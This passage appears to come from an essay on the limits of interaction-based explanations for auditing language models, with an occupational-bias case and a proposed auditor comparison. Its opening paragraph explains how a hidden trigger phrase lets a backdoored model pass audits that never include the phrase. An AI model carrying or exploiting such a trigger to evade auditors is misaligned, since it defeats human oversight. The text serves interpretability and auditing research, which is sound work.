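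Hidden triggers are harder to detect. Suppose a model behaves normally unless a particular phrase appears in the prompt. An auditor who extracts interactions from a prompt without that phrase can't find the trigger, because every masked version contains only words from the original prompt. The explanation would perfectly match the model's outputs on all those versions without revealing the trigger.

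Interactions also don't locate a cause inside the network. They can show someone who wants to remove SaulLM's occupational bias which combinations of words produce it, but not which parameters or activations to change. Vitry and colleagues could remove their suspected shortcuts because they had defined them as directions in the activations, although that definition doesn't guarantee an exact sum.

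Defenders of interactions can reply that the same interactions recur in different inputs, so what an analyst learns from one input is evidence about others. Zhang, Ren and Lou provide some support for this by listing recurring interactions for pictures of faces and motorbikes.

But each list covered a single class of pictures with matching parts. Qin and colleagues found that interactions in language models were unstable. If interactions change that much between two versions of one question, their recurrence in ordinary inputs is little evidence that they will recur in unusual ones. Generalising from one input to another is an empirical step, as it is for a CAV or a discovered concept, and the theorem gives it no extra support.

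The occupational bias could be used to test whether exact accounting helps in practice. One auditor would extract the interactions from a set of legal cases and use them to predict which changes of occupation, age or gender alter the verdict. A second auditor would attempt the same task after only masking the ten phrases one at a time in the full text, which takes 11 runs of the model per case instead of 1,024. Running the model on the altered cases would then show whether the first auditor's extra runs had improved the predictions.
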